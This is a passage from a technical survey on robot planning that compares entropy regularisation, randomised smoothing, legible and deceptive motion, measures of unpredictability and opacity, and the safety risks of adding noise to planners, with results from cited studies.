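where T is the number of steps in a run and the last term is the entropy of the next state. Training on this reward maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return under r, over a set of altered transition probabilities. To compute the last term, the designer needs to know a good deal about the transitions, although it drops out if they are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

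The size of the set is at least the policy's entropy added up over the run, so a larger α protects against larger changes. It doesn't necessarily give a better guarantee, because a policy that chooses uniformly among all actions has the most entropy but may have a very low guaranteed return. The set also differs from those that designers normally use, so someone who knows each transition probability to within 5% can't get a guarantee directly from the theorem.

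Eysenbach and Levine trained policies to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. The policy from standard training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the entropy-regularised policy took many routes and often avoided it. In another task, the policies had to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the shift in the hole's position that would worsen each policy's performance most. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the shifts were small. Only the entropy-regularised policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither worked at larger shifts.

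These tests meet the condition from the two-door problem, because the optimiser could respond to the policy but not to its individual draws. The comparison used two different learning algorithms, so entropy may not explain the whole gap. A further test isolates the effect of entropy better because it varied the entropy weight α within one algorithm. The researchers moved the puck partway through a run, and only the policy with the largest α coped with large displacements.

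The entropy-regularised policy also differs from a deterministic one with noise added. In a navigation task with penalised areas near the start, it behaved almost deterministically beside them and became more random later, where there was room. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to the deterministic policy helped it get round a new obstacle, but also took it into the penalised areas.

### When the entropy bonus misleads

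The entropy bonus can also make an agent choose the wrong action. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, point out that some tasks require precise actions at critical moments, when almost any deviation leads to failure. A good policy has low entropy at those moments and so earns only a small bonus. But after a failure, all actions may be equally bad, so the agent can choose among them at random and collect a large bonus. In an earlier state, the agent can then rate an action that leads to failure above the correct one.

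Their smallest example has a good state and a bad one, with actions ranging from −1 to 1. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. If all actions in a range of width w give reward r, the regularised value of that range is r + α ln w. With α = 1, the good state has a value of 1 + ln 0.2 ≈ −0.61, since the actions that give −20 add almost nothing. The bad state has a value of −1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.31, so the agent heads for it.

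Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm, learned to go to the bad state when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the example. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state. The regularised objective favours the good state once the entropy weight α falls below about 0.87. But for any positive α, it favours the bad state again if the reward there is close enough to the best reward in the good state, while still below it. More training wouldn't help, because the wrong policy is the best one under the regularised objective. Zhang and colleagues also prove that one can add states to an MDP so that its true best policy stays the same but the entropy-regularised one becomes as bad as the worst policy available.

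They then compared the two algorithms on six simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor by controlling its four rotors separately, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC learned well with a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed with the realistic one. It did better than PPO at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall, and making a one-legged robot hop. PPO settled on a policy that left it stuck in front of the wall, while the entropy bonus kept SAC exploring.

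To check that entropy caused the failures, the researchers trained a version of SAC that also estimates values without the entropy bonus, and uses these wherever the two estimates differ too much. The table gives mean returns, plus or minus one standard deviation (higher is better).

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed weight of 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
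| SAC, automatically tuned weight | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC, bonus removed where it misleads | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor's improvement is clearer than the vehicle's, because the vehicle's scores vary between runs by about as much as they improved. Tuning a single weight for all states was less reliable and made the quadrotor perform worse. Zhang and colleagues don't propose their fix for general use, because comparing the two estimates at every state becomes unrealistic with many action dimensions.

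In the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, the central action of SAC's policy was itself wrong at the critical moments. Training with the bonus and then switching off the randomness by always taking that action therefore wouldn't have helped.

Training against an adversary can also make a policy robust, without any entropy bonus. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that trained simulated walking robots while an adversary slightly distorted what they observed. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the return under the worst attack rose from −3,107 to 1,648, but the return without an attack fell from 5,381 to 1,709. Across four robots, the return without an attack fell by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute this loss to training that gets stuck in cautious policies, since in theory one policy can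 be best both with and without the attacks they consider. They recovered part of the lost return by varying the adversary's strength.

### Randomised smoothing

Despite its name, randomised smoothing does not make behaviour random. It adds noise to the input of a learned model f, runs the model on many noisy copies, and averages the outputs:

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where ε is the noise, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The average changes less than f does when someone tampers slightly with the input. With enough copies, the same input also gives almost the same output every time, so smoothing does nothing to hide a planner's next move.

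*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that predict where another car will go. A self-driving car relies on such predictions to plan. In the attacks, the other car changes its recent path by up to a metre, in a way that a real car could drive, so that the model mispredicts what it will do next. The researchers added noise either to that car's recorded positions or to its controls, such as acceleration, and averaged 20 predictions. The table shows the mean error, in metres, of one model, Trajectron++, on recordings from German roundabouts.

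| Smoothing | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Position noise of 0.25 m, after training only | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Control noise equivalent to 1 m, after training only | 0.79 | 10.60 | 10.09 |
| Control noise equivalent to 0.25 m, during training too | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |

The best version cut the error under a small attack by about 90%, but tripled the error without one. Too much control noise doubled the error under a small attack. Results also varied between models and settings. For ADAPT, another prediction model, control noise halved the error under the largest attack on simulated left turns, from 2.95 to 1.43 metres, without raising the error when there was no attack. For Trajectron++ on the same turns, the best smoothing lowered the error under that attack only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres. A designer therefore has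 to test the type and amount of noise on the specific model, including against attacks designed for the smoothed version.

Averaging is riskier for plans than for predictions. If a planner passes an obstacle on the left for half of the noisy copies and on the right for the other half, the average plan leads straight into it.

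## Deciding who should be unable to predict what, and measuring it

Before measuring how unpredictable a planner is, its designer has to decide who should be unable to predict what. An intruder planning to ambush the courier robot should not be able to predict its route, but a pedestrian who steps in front of it should know that it will stop. In *Predictable Interval MDPs through Entropy Regularization* (2024), van Zutphen, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues list cybersecurity and surveillance among the applications that benefit from high entropy. They consider predictability highly desirable for machines that have to cooperate with people or with each other.

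### The case for predictable behaviour

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no incentive to be easy to predict, and an entropy bonus pushes it the other way. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise unpredictability instead. Their agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − k h,

where h is the average uncertainty per step about the next state, for an observer who knows the current one, and k sets how much predictability counts relative to reward.

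They prove that some deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible h. Fixing the action in each state leaves the observer unsure only of how the environment will respond. Van Zutphen and colleagues prove a similar result for designers who know only an interval for each transition probability and want to minimise the worst-case sum of cost and entropy. A designer whose only extra goal is predictability therefore does not need to randomise.

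The agent can also avoid situations in which its surroundings react erratically. In an example from van Zutphen and colleagues, one robot inspects the four quarters of a field in clockwise order, and another removes weeds from whichever quarter its planner selects. If the weeding robot is working where the inspector is about to go, the inspector makes an unpredictable evasive move. Penalising entropy favours plans that keep the weeding robot out of the inspector's way, even if some weeds are removed later as a result.

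Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their method on simulated motorway driving. With k = 1, the agent drove about 10% slower than one trained without the penalty and stopped overtaking. Its entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51. Runs, which end early after a crash, lasted 29.6 steps on average instead of 24.4. Reward per step fell from 0.77 to 0.71, but total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because the runs were longer.

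The entropy rates are negative because positions and speeds are continuous, and the entropy of continuous quantities can be below zero. It also depends on the units (switching from metres to centimetres adds 6.6 bits per coordinate), so comparisons are meaningful only in the same units.

At a roundabout, the penalty instead led the agents to keep up a constant high speed, because most of the uncertainty arose there and they could reduce it by leaving quickly. Predictable driving is not necessarily careful, so it needs safety constraints as much as random driving does.

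### Legible motion

Entropy measures how well an observer could predict the robot after learning its habits. A passer-by who has never seen the robot must judge from its movements alone. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it quickly reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the movement an observer can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for. If the arm curves outwards early on, the observer can tell sooner, although the path is longer and less expected. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

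*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a general formula for legibility,

∫ P(g | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where g is the robot's true goal and the weight f(t) is larger for earlier times. The score is high if an observer assigns a high probability to the true goal from early on.

To compute it, the designer needs a model of how the observer guesses. A common model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. Suppose the robot is heading for one of two doors, each 10 metres away, in directions that differ by about 33 degrees. If cost is distance in metres and the observer initially thinks both doors equally likely, the model gives each door a probability proportional to exp(d), where d is how much closer the robot has come to that door. After 4 metres straight towards the left door, the robot is 4 metres closer to it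 and 3 metres closer to the right one, so the left door has a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73%. If the robot instead travels 4 metres in a direction about 23 degrees further left, it is 3.5 metres closer to the left door and only 1.6 metres closer to the right one, so the left door has a probability of 87%.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust in the robot and sense of safety. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far exaggerated motion could depart from what an observer expects, and tested the results on novices. Legibility increased within the limit, but motion beyond it confused people and made them less confident about what the robot intended. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that jitter or abrupt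 replanning can surprise even someone who knows where the robot is going.

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) adds a legibility term to the planning objective of a robot that moves among pedestrians, alongside the usual terms for safety, efficiency and obstacle avoidance. This approach still allows randomness, since a robot can choose its destination at random and then move so that everyone nearby can tell where it is going.

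### Predictable in one respect only

The courier robot can choose its route at random and still give way to pedestrians every time. The entropy of its route is then 1.58 bits, and the entropy of its response to someone stepping in front of it is zero. The designer achieves this by making giving way a hard constraint and randomising only the choices that remain. The constraint lets an opponent stop the robot by standing in front of it, but the designer will usually accept that because without the constraint the robot would sometimes fail to stop for people.

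The two kinds of observer also need different amounts of warning. A pedestrian needs to know what the robot will do in the next few seconds, while an intruder may need several minutes to get into position. A turn signal at the last junction therefore helps the pedestrian but usually comes too late for the intruder, unless the intruder is already waiting there.

If the observers stand in different places, the robot can show its intentions to one and hide them from another. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) wrote a planner for this problem in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*. It scores each path by how legible the path is to friendly observers and how illegible it is to hostile ones, counting only the part each observer can see. In one simulated scene, a friendly and a hostile observer watched overlapping areas in front of the possible goals. A straight path had a legibility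 of 0.438 for both. The planner found a path that raised legibility for the friendly observer to 0.540 and stayed entirely out of the hostile observer's sight.

This worked because the robot could avoid the hostile observer's area. In another scene, the hostile observer's area lay inside the friendly observer's, and the planner gave the hostile observer four times as much weight. The robot feinted towards a false goal, which misled both observers about equally. Legibility fell from 0.431 to 0.368 for the hostile observer and from 0.442 to 0.369 for the friendly one.

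The planner's feints fool an observer who assumes that the robot takes efficient paths, but they are not random, so they don't fool one who knows the planner. Yammanuru and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may learn to recognise a repeated deception, and suggest varying the false goals. A designer who expects the observer to learn therefore needs randomness, and a measure of it that doesn't assume a naive observer.

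### Entropy of actions and of trajectories

A designer can apply Shannon's formula to each choice of action or to the whole trajectory. Suppose again that route A leaves the depot by the north gate, while routes B and C share the south gate and then fork. If the robot tosses a coin at the depot and another at the fork, each choice has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two options allow. The robot then takes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each.

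The whole trajectory then has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The robot can increase this by leaving through the south gate two thirds of the time, because that gate leads to a further choice. This lowers the entropy of the choice at the depot to 0.92 bits, but it makes all three routes equally likely and raises the total to 1.58 bits. Savas and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show that randomising each action uniformly doesn't always maximise the entropy of the trajectory. They compute the total as Σ ξ(s)L(s), where ξ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s and L(s) is the entropy of the next state.

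Random actions may also make no difference to the route. Suppose a robot chooses uniformly among four motor commands, three of which take it to the same square. Its choice of action has an entropy of 2 bits, but its next position has only 0.81 bits. If all four commands lead to the same square, ten steps produce 20 bits of action entropy and a perfectly predictable path. The designer should therefore compute entropy over whatever the observer wants to predict, such as the street the robot will take, and count action sequences that lead to the same result as one outcome.

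### Why loops inflate trajectory entropy

Trajectory entropy has a flaw of its own when the robot can go round in circles. Savas and colleagues give an example with a single state in which the agent either stays, with probability 1 − δ, or leaves for good, with probability δ. It stays for 1/δ steps on average, and the entropy of its trajectory is

−[(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) + δ log₂ δ] / δ.

| Chance of leaving at each step | Average number of steps | Trajectory entropy |
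|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 bits |
| 1/10 | 10 | 4.7 bits |
| 1/100 | 100 | 8.1 bits |
| 0 | never leaves | 0 bits |

The entropy grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so no policy of this kind maximises it. All of this entropy comes from uncertainty about when the agent will leave, since there is only one way out. A courier robot that maximised trajectory entropy could therefore circle the depot for hours and then always take the same route.

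Savas and colleagues deal with this by capping the expected time the agent takes to finish. In one of their grid worlds, the fastest policy takes about 14 steps. With the cap at 14, the agent randomised only among the shortest paths, but with the cap at 60 it used many more squares. Trajectory entropy can therefore be used to compare two policies only if they take similar amounts of time. If the time of arrival doesn't matter to the opponent, the designer can avoid the problem by computing the entropy of the route alone.

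### Entropy rate for endless tasks

A guard robot that patrols for ever has no final trajectory. If it keeps making random choices at a steady rate, its total entropy is infinite, whether it adds a hundredth of a bit per step or two bits. The entropy rate is the average per step,

lim (1/k) H(X₀, …, Xₖ) as k → ∞,

where Xₖ is the state at step k. For a policy that depends only on the current state, it equals Σ μ(s)L(s), where μ(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s. If the guard chooses uniformly among four rooms each time it is in the central hall, and always returns to the hall after visiting a room, it adds 2 bits on every other step. Its entropy rate is 1 bit per step.

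Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, explain why designers of such robots should not maximise total entropy instead. The total stays finite only if the behaviour eventually becomes deterministic, so a method that requires a finite total will produce a robot that is unpredictable at first and completely predictable from then on. The weakness of the entropy rate is that it ignores any finite initial period. A robot that takes a random route to its post and then circles the post in a fixed direction has an entropy rate of zero, even though the random route would make an ambush on the way hard to plan.

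A map of where the robot spends its time can't replace the entropy rate. In a footnote, Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe an agent that moves back and forth between two states and almost never does anything else. At a random moment it is about equally likely to be in either state, so its position has an entropy of about 1 bit, but anyone who sees it once can almost always predict where it will be next. The map is the right measure only for an opponent who hasn't watched the robot.

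### Counting only the agent's own choices

Suppose the courier robot tosses a coin at the depot, but on the south road a traffic controller sends half of all vehicles down B and half down C. The trajectory entropy is still 1.5 bits, but only 1 bit comes from the robot. The other half bit comes from the controller, and it disappears if the controller starts sending everyone down B.

Causal entropy leaves out the environment's share. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, define it, for actions A and states S, as

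Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

Each term in the causal entropy is the uncertainty about the agent's next action for someone who knows everything that has happened so far. The causal entropy is 1 bit in the traffic controller example, and it would be 1.5 bits if the robot made the second choice itself.

The definition is "causal" because it doesn't use later states, which an observer at the depot doesn't know yet. If it did use them, the depot choice would add nothing to the measured unpredictability, since anyone who knows that the robot ended up on route A also knows that it left by the north gate.

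Causal entropy suits designers who want to know how much randomness their own planner contributes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues want a drone to vary its flights as much as possible while it tests how another drone reacts to traffic, and variation caused by gusts of wind would be a poor substitute. But causal entropy measures randomness in actions, so it increases even when the planner chooses at random among motor commands that all have the same effect.

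Uncertainty may hinder an observer whether it comes from the agent or from its environment. Savas and colleagues let their policies exploit randomness in the environment, which made the agent harder to follow than randomising its actions alone. Whether to count that randomness depends on whether the opponent can predict it. For example, a traffic controller's decisions offer little protection against an opponent who can bribe the controller.

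### The largest probability of any trajectory

An ambusher who gets one guess per trip succeeds with probability max Pr(τ), the largest probability of any trajectory τ, as in the three-route game.

High entropy doesn't guarantee that this number is low. Suppose a robot takes the main road half the time, and otherwise chooses uniformly among 1,024 routes through the back streets. The choice between main road and back streets contributes 1 bit of entropy, and the choice of back-street route contributes 5 (10 bits, half the time), for a total of 6 bits. A uniform choice among 64 routes also has an entropy of 6 bits. But an observer who guesses "main road" is right half the time, while no guess about the 64 routes is right more than 1.6% of the time.

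A designer might therefore require that no trajectory has a probability above some cap d. This works when all the randomness comes from the planner, but in a noisy environment a planner can sometimes meet the cap without randomising at all, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show with a deliberately extreme example. In a delivery version of it, a robot serves 20 customers, one of whom places an order at random each morning. Every trajectory then has a probability of at most 5%, even if the robot always takes the same route to each customer. If one of the customers can be reached by only one route, no policy can get the largest probability below 5%. A deterministic policy, which has zero causal entropy, therefore meets any achievable cap, even though an opponent who hears about the order knows exactly where to wait.

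Long runs cause the same problem. If the environment's most likely response at each step has a probability of 90%, the most likely sequence of 100 steps has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, whatever the planner does. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that earlier work on lane changing and on imitating household power use set caps on the probability of indefinitely long paths, which are trivially satisfied.

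The choice between a cap and a causal-entropy threshold matters less in a deterministic environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that in such an environment, one can compute for any cap a threshold that is achievable in exactly the same cases, at the same level of performance. A particular policy may still meet one and not the other, as in the example of the robot with the main road.

### How many questions an observer needs

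An opponent who can search has more than one guess. The number of yes-no questions needed to identify the route depends on which questions the opponent can ask. If each question can cover any group of routes ("is it north of the river?"), the average is less than one question above the lower limit that entropy sets. If each question can name only one option, and the opponent tries the likeliest first, the average for n options is

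p₁ + 2p₂ + … + (n − 1)pₙ₋₁ + (n − 1)pₙ,

where p₁ is the largest probability and pₙ the smallest. The last two terms have the same factor because a "no" to every other option settles the matter. For the two robots with 6 bits of entropy, the measures disagree:

| | Main road or 1,024 back routes | 64 equal routes |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Best single guess is right | 50% | 1.6% |
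| Questions about any group of routes | 6 | 6 |
| Questions about one route at a time | 257 | 32 |

The robot with 64 equally likely routes is much safer against an ambusher who has a single attempt. The robot with 1,024 back routes does better on average against a searcher who checks roads one at a time, although half of those searches end at the first road.

Savas and colleagues apply the one-at-a-time formula to the possible next states at each step and add up the results, weighted by the expected number of visits to each state. They compared their method with one by Paruchuri and colleagues on an MDP with 200 randomly connected states, and required only a 50% chance of completing the task. Following the agent took about twice as many questions under their policy as under the one from Paruchuri and colleagues' method.

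Adding up questions step by step can exaggerate how unpredictable a robot is, because the formula gives one question wherever two next states are possible, however lopsided the odds. If a robot passes ten forks and goes straight on with probability 99% at each, the total is ten questions. Yet its route has an entropy of only 0.8 bits, and an observer who guesses that it will go straight on at every fork will be right 90% of the time.

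### Keeping one secret

Sometimes the designer wants to hide a single fact rather than the route. Suppose a courier robot carries medicine on one trip in three, and thieves want to know which trips. If the robot takes route A when it has medicine and otherwise tosses a coin between B and C, all three routes are equally likely and the entropy of the route is at its maximum. But anyone who sees the robot on route A knows it is carrying medicine. If the robot always takes A, the route has zero entropy, and thieves learn nothing about the cargo from the route.

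The relevant property is opacity. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, measure it by the entropy of the secret Z that remains after the observer has seen Y,

H(Z|Y) = −Σ Pr(z, y) log₂ Pr(z|y).

The secret has an entropy of 0.92 bits before the thieves see anything. The entropy stays at 0.92 bits if the robot always takes A, and falls to zero if A is reserved for medicine.

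An older definition of opacity requires only that the observer can never be certain of the secret. Shi and colleagues object that a system can meet this definition even when the observer is 99% sure, which leaves only 0.08 bits of entropy. Their own measure is symmetric, so evidence that the robot is *not* carrying medicine also counts as a leak. That is appropriate if the thieves want to avoid wasting an ambush, but less so if only a positive identification does harm.

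To link entropy to the observer's mistakes, Shi and colleagues cite Fano's inequality. If the secret has n possible values, the observer guesses wrongly with a probability of at least

(H(Z|Y) − 1) / log₂(n − 1).

With 16 possible starting points that all remain equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits and the formula gives a lower bound of 77% on the observer's error rate, compared with the true figure of 94%. The formula breaks down for a yes-no secret because its denominator, log₂(2 − 1), is zero. A sharper form of the inequality still works in that case. For example, it implies that an observer with half a bit of uncertainty is wrong at least 11% of the time.

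Conditioning on what the observer has seen is also useful for routes. Against the opponent who watches the depot gates, tossing a coin between B and C works better than choosing uniformly among all three routes. The uniform choice has the higher plain entropy, at 1.58 bits compared with 1 bit for the coin toss. But once the opponent has seen the gate, the coin toss still has 1 bit of entropy and the uniform choice has only 0.67 on average.

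### Different plans are not necessarily random

A planner can produce many different plans without any randomness. Diverse planning, a branch of AI planning, aims to find a set of plans that differ in ways that matter to the user. Abdelwahed, Toniolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic*, let the designer choose the features that make plans different, such as their cost or the order in which they achieve their goals. Plans that agree on every feature count as one behaviour, even if their actions differ. The program finds a plan, forbids its behaviour, searches for another plan, and repeats this until it has enough or no new behaviour remains. The score is the number of distinct behaviours,

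|{b(π) : π in the set}|,

where b(π) is the behaviour of plan π. Five plans with three distinct behaviours among them score 3.

The purpose is to give an agent or a person alternatives to choose from, or to uncover several weaknesses in a computer network instead of one. The score contains no probabilities, so it can't show whether anyone could predict the next plan. Suppose a courier company finds seven very different routes for its robot and assigns one to each day of the week. The behaviour count is 7, and the entropy calculated from route frequencies alone is 2.8 bits, but an opponent who knows the schedule can predict the route every day.

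Conversely, tossing a coin to choose between the left and right pavements of the same street is random but not diverse, because an ambusher can block the street without knowing the result. A designer who wants protection from ambushes should first find routes that don't share a likely point of attack, and then draw one at random, independently for each trip.

### Choosing a measure

If the designer knows the loss each correct prediction would cause, the worst expected loss is a better guide than any of these measures. Otherwise, the choice of measure depends mainly on what the observer sees and how many guesses they get.

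| Purpose | Measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Let a passer-by see where the robot is going | Legibility | Exaggerated motion confuses people |
| Make long-run behaviour easy to learn | Low entropy rate | Predictable behaviour can still be dangerous |
| Keep a learned planner from settling on one action | Entropy per action | Different actions may lead to the same route |
| Hide a route when the opponent's aims are unknown | Entropy of the route, given what the opponent has seen | One route may still be very likely; if the measure includes timing, loops inflate it |
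| Keep an endless patrol unpredictable | Entropy rate | It ignores the beginning |
| Check how much variety the planner itself adds | Causal entropy | It counts actions that make no difference |
| Defeat an ambusher with one guess | Largest probability of any route | Noise in the environment can satisfy a cap |
| Slow down a searcher | Expected number of questions | The result depends on which questions the searcher can ask |
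| Hide one fact | Opacity | The rest of the behaviour may be fully predictable |
| Offer real alternatives | Number of distinct behaviours | A fixed order makes them predictable |

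## How added noise takes a safe planner out of its safe set

The quickest way to make a planner less predictable is to take a deterministic one that already satisfies its constraints and add noise to its actions. Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, warn that randomness added to a system ad hoc "could easily compromise its correctness". A proof that the original planner is safe covers only the actions it would take in the states it would reach, so it doesn't cover the other actions and states that the noise introduces.

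### Small risks compound

One common method is to replace the planner's action, with some small probability, by one drawn uniformly from all the available actions. Suppose this happens on 1% of steps, and that one action in ten is unsafe. The chance of an unsafe action is then only 0.1% per step, but over 200 steps it grows to

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%,

and over 1,000 steps to 63%.

To keep the total risk at 1% over 200 steps, the designer would have to cut the risk per step to about 0.005%, which allows one random action in every 2,000 steps. About nine runs in ten would then contain no random action, so an opponent could predict them as easily as before.

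This calculation treats the steps as independent. In real motion they rarely are, because a robot's position depends on where it was a moment earlier. Patil and Tanaka (2022) explain in *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* that this correlation makes the exact risk of a whole run hard to compute. Planners therefore often use Boole's inequality, by which the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. Here that bound is 20%, close to the 18% for independent steps.

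### Deviations accumulate

Noise that is harmless at each step can also carry the robot out of its safe set over many steps. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a corridor with a wall 1 m to each side, and at each step noise pushes it sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the robot doesn't correct these errors, their variances add up. After 100 steps the variance of its sideways position is 100 × 25 = 2,500 cm², so the standard deviation is 50 cm.

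Each wall is now two standard deviations away. If the noise follows a bell curve, the robot has a 2.3% chance of ending beyond the line of the left wall. It may also have touched the wall earlier and drifted back. From the moment it reaches the wall, the noise is equally likely to take it further out or back in, so for every run that ends beyond the line, there is an equally likely one that touched the line and returned. This is the reflection principle, which Patil and Tanaka use in their bounds. The chance of touching the left wall is therefore twice as high, 4.6%, and the chance of touching either wall is about 9%. After 400 steps, it is 63%.

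Boole's inequality gives no useful bound here, because the chances of being beyond a wall at each of the 100 steps add up to more than 100%. A robot that strays beyond the wall tends to stay there for many steps, and the sum counts every one of them. Checking less often lowers the sum but can miss a collision between two checks. Patil and Tanaka avoid both problems by bounding the risk in continuous time, and in their ground-robot example, this bound was tighter than the step-by-step sum.

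The robot can stop the drift by steering back. If it corrects half of its deviation at each step, the standard deviation settles at about 5.8 cm, however long the corridor is. But if the designer added the noise to vary the robot's path, the steering removes most of that variety.

Some methods draw the noise only once per run. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares one such learning method with one that adds fresh noise at every step, and reports that the learning curves vary much more with fresh noise. In the corridor, though, a single draw is more dangerous because the errors don't cancel out. A robot that repeats the same 5 cm sideways error at every step would be 5 m off course after 100 steps.

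### Mixing and averaging

If one path passes to the left of an obstacle and another passes to the right, their average can run straight into it. This problem arises in randomised smoothing and when a designer describes the planner's randomness with a single bell curve.

Suppose the obstacle, with an allowance for the robot's width, extends 0.5 m to either side of the centre line, and the two safe paths pass 1 m to the left and 1 m to the right. A planner that picks one of these paths by coin toss and adds jitter with a standard deviation of 10 cm hits the obstacle less than once in a million runs. A normal distribution with the same mean and overall standard deviation peaks in the middle of the obstacle, and 38% of the paths drawn from it hit. It also has the highest entropy of any distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so a designer who looked only at entropy would prefer it.

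Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a widely used planning method, takes averages of this kind. It generates many noisy variants of its current plan, weights each in proportion to exp(−J/τ), where J is the variant's cost and a smaller τ favours low-cost variants more strongly, and uses the weighted average as its new plan. In *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization*, Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) simulated a car steering among several obstacles. When the planner sampled from a single bell curve, the average kept the car pointing at the obstacle ahead, and the planner had to reject 56% of the paths it sampled. With two bell curves, which could represent left and right separately, it rejected 51%. A rejected path wastes computing time but is not a crash, and the gap disappeared when the planner updated its plan five times before each action.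 In a further test, an obstacle grew during planning until the route on the right became worse than the one on the left. The planner with two bell curves still had the left route available and switched to it, while the planner with one had settled on the right and had difficulty switching.

MPPI applies only the first action of each plan before computing a new one. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) notes that a plan straight through an obstacle can therefore be acceptable for a while, since the planner eventually settles on passing left or right. The robot must still have room to turn at that point. *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* (2024) offers a more direct fix, in which the planner first sorts the sampled paths into clusters so that it doesn't average across neighbouring clusters. This adds little computing time.

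Tossing a new coin at every step has much the same effect as averaging. Suppose the robot is ten steps from the obstacle and can shift 10 cm left or right at each step. Ten shifts in the same direction move it 1 m to the side, which is safe. If the planner tosses a coin for each shift, the left and right shifts mostly cancel, and the robot gets past the obstacle in only 11% of runs. Randomising step by step can reproduce a random choice between whole plans only if later choices may depend on earlier ones, so here the planner should toss one coin and use the result for all ten shifts.

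### States that are already lost

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. Suppose its deterministic planner starts braking 10.5 m from a wall, which leaves half a metre to spare. If noise replaces the braking command with "keep going" for a quarter of a second, the vehicle travels another 2.5 m, leaving 8 m to the wall. A check of its position would still pass, but the state is already unrecoverable. Even with full braking from that point, the vehicle hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s.

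The designer therefore can't make the noise safe by rejecting only actions that cause an immediate collision. The vehicle was still more than 10 m from the wall when it took the harmful action, which was to keep going.

*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls an unrecoverable state an "inevitable collision state". A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so it can't avoid such states by stopping. If it needs 200 m to turn round and enters a valley that narrows to 150 m and ends in a cliff it can't climb over, a collision may be inevitable long before the aircraft is near any rock.

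A recovery policy, which takes over when the agent gets into trouble, helps only if its actions still work despite the noise. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tests this on a simulated running robot, retraining it at each noise level and adding noise to both the normal and the recovery actions.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Mean reward | Mean number of falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
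| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The number of falls varied between training runs by about as much as its mean, so the small rise at a noise level of 0.05 may be chance. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery actions, and the method failed. A designer who wants random behaviour should at least switch off the noise when the recovery policy takes over.

### Planning with a margin

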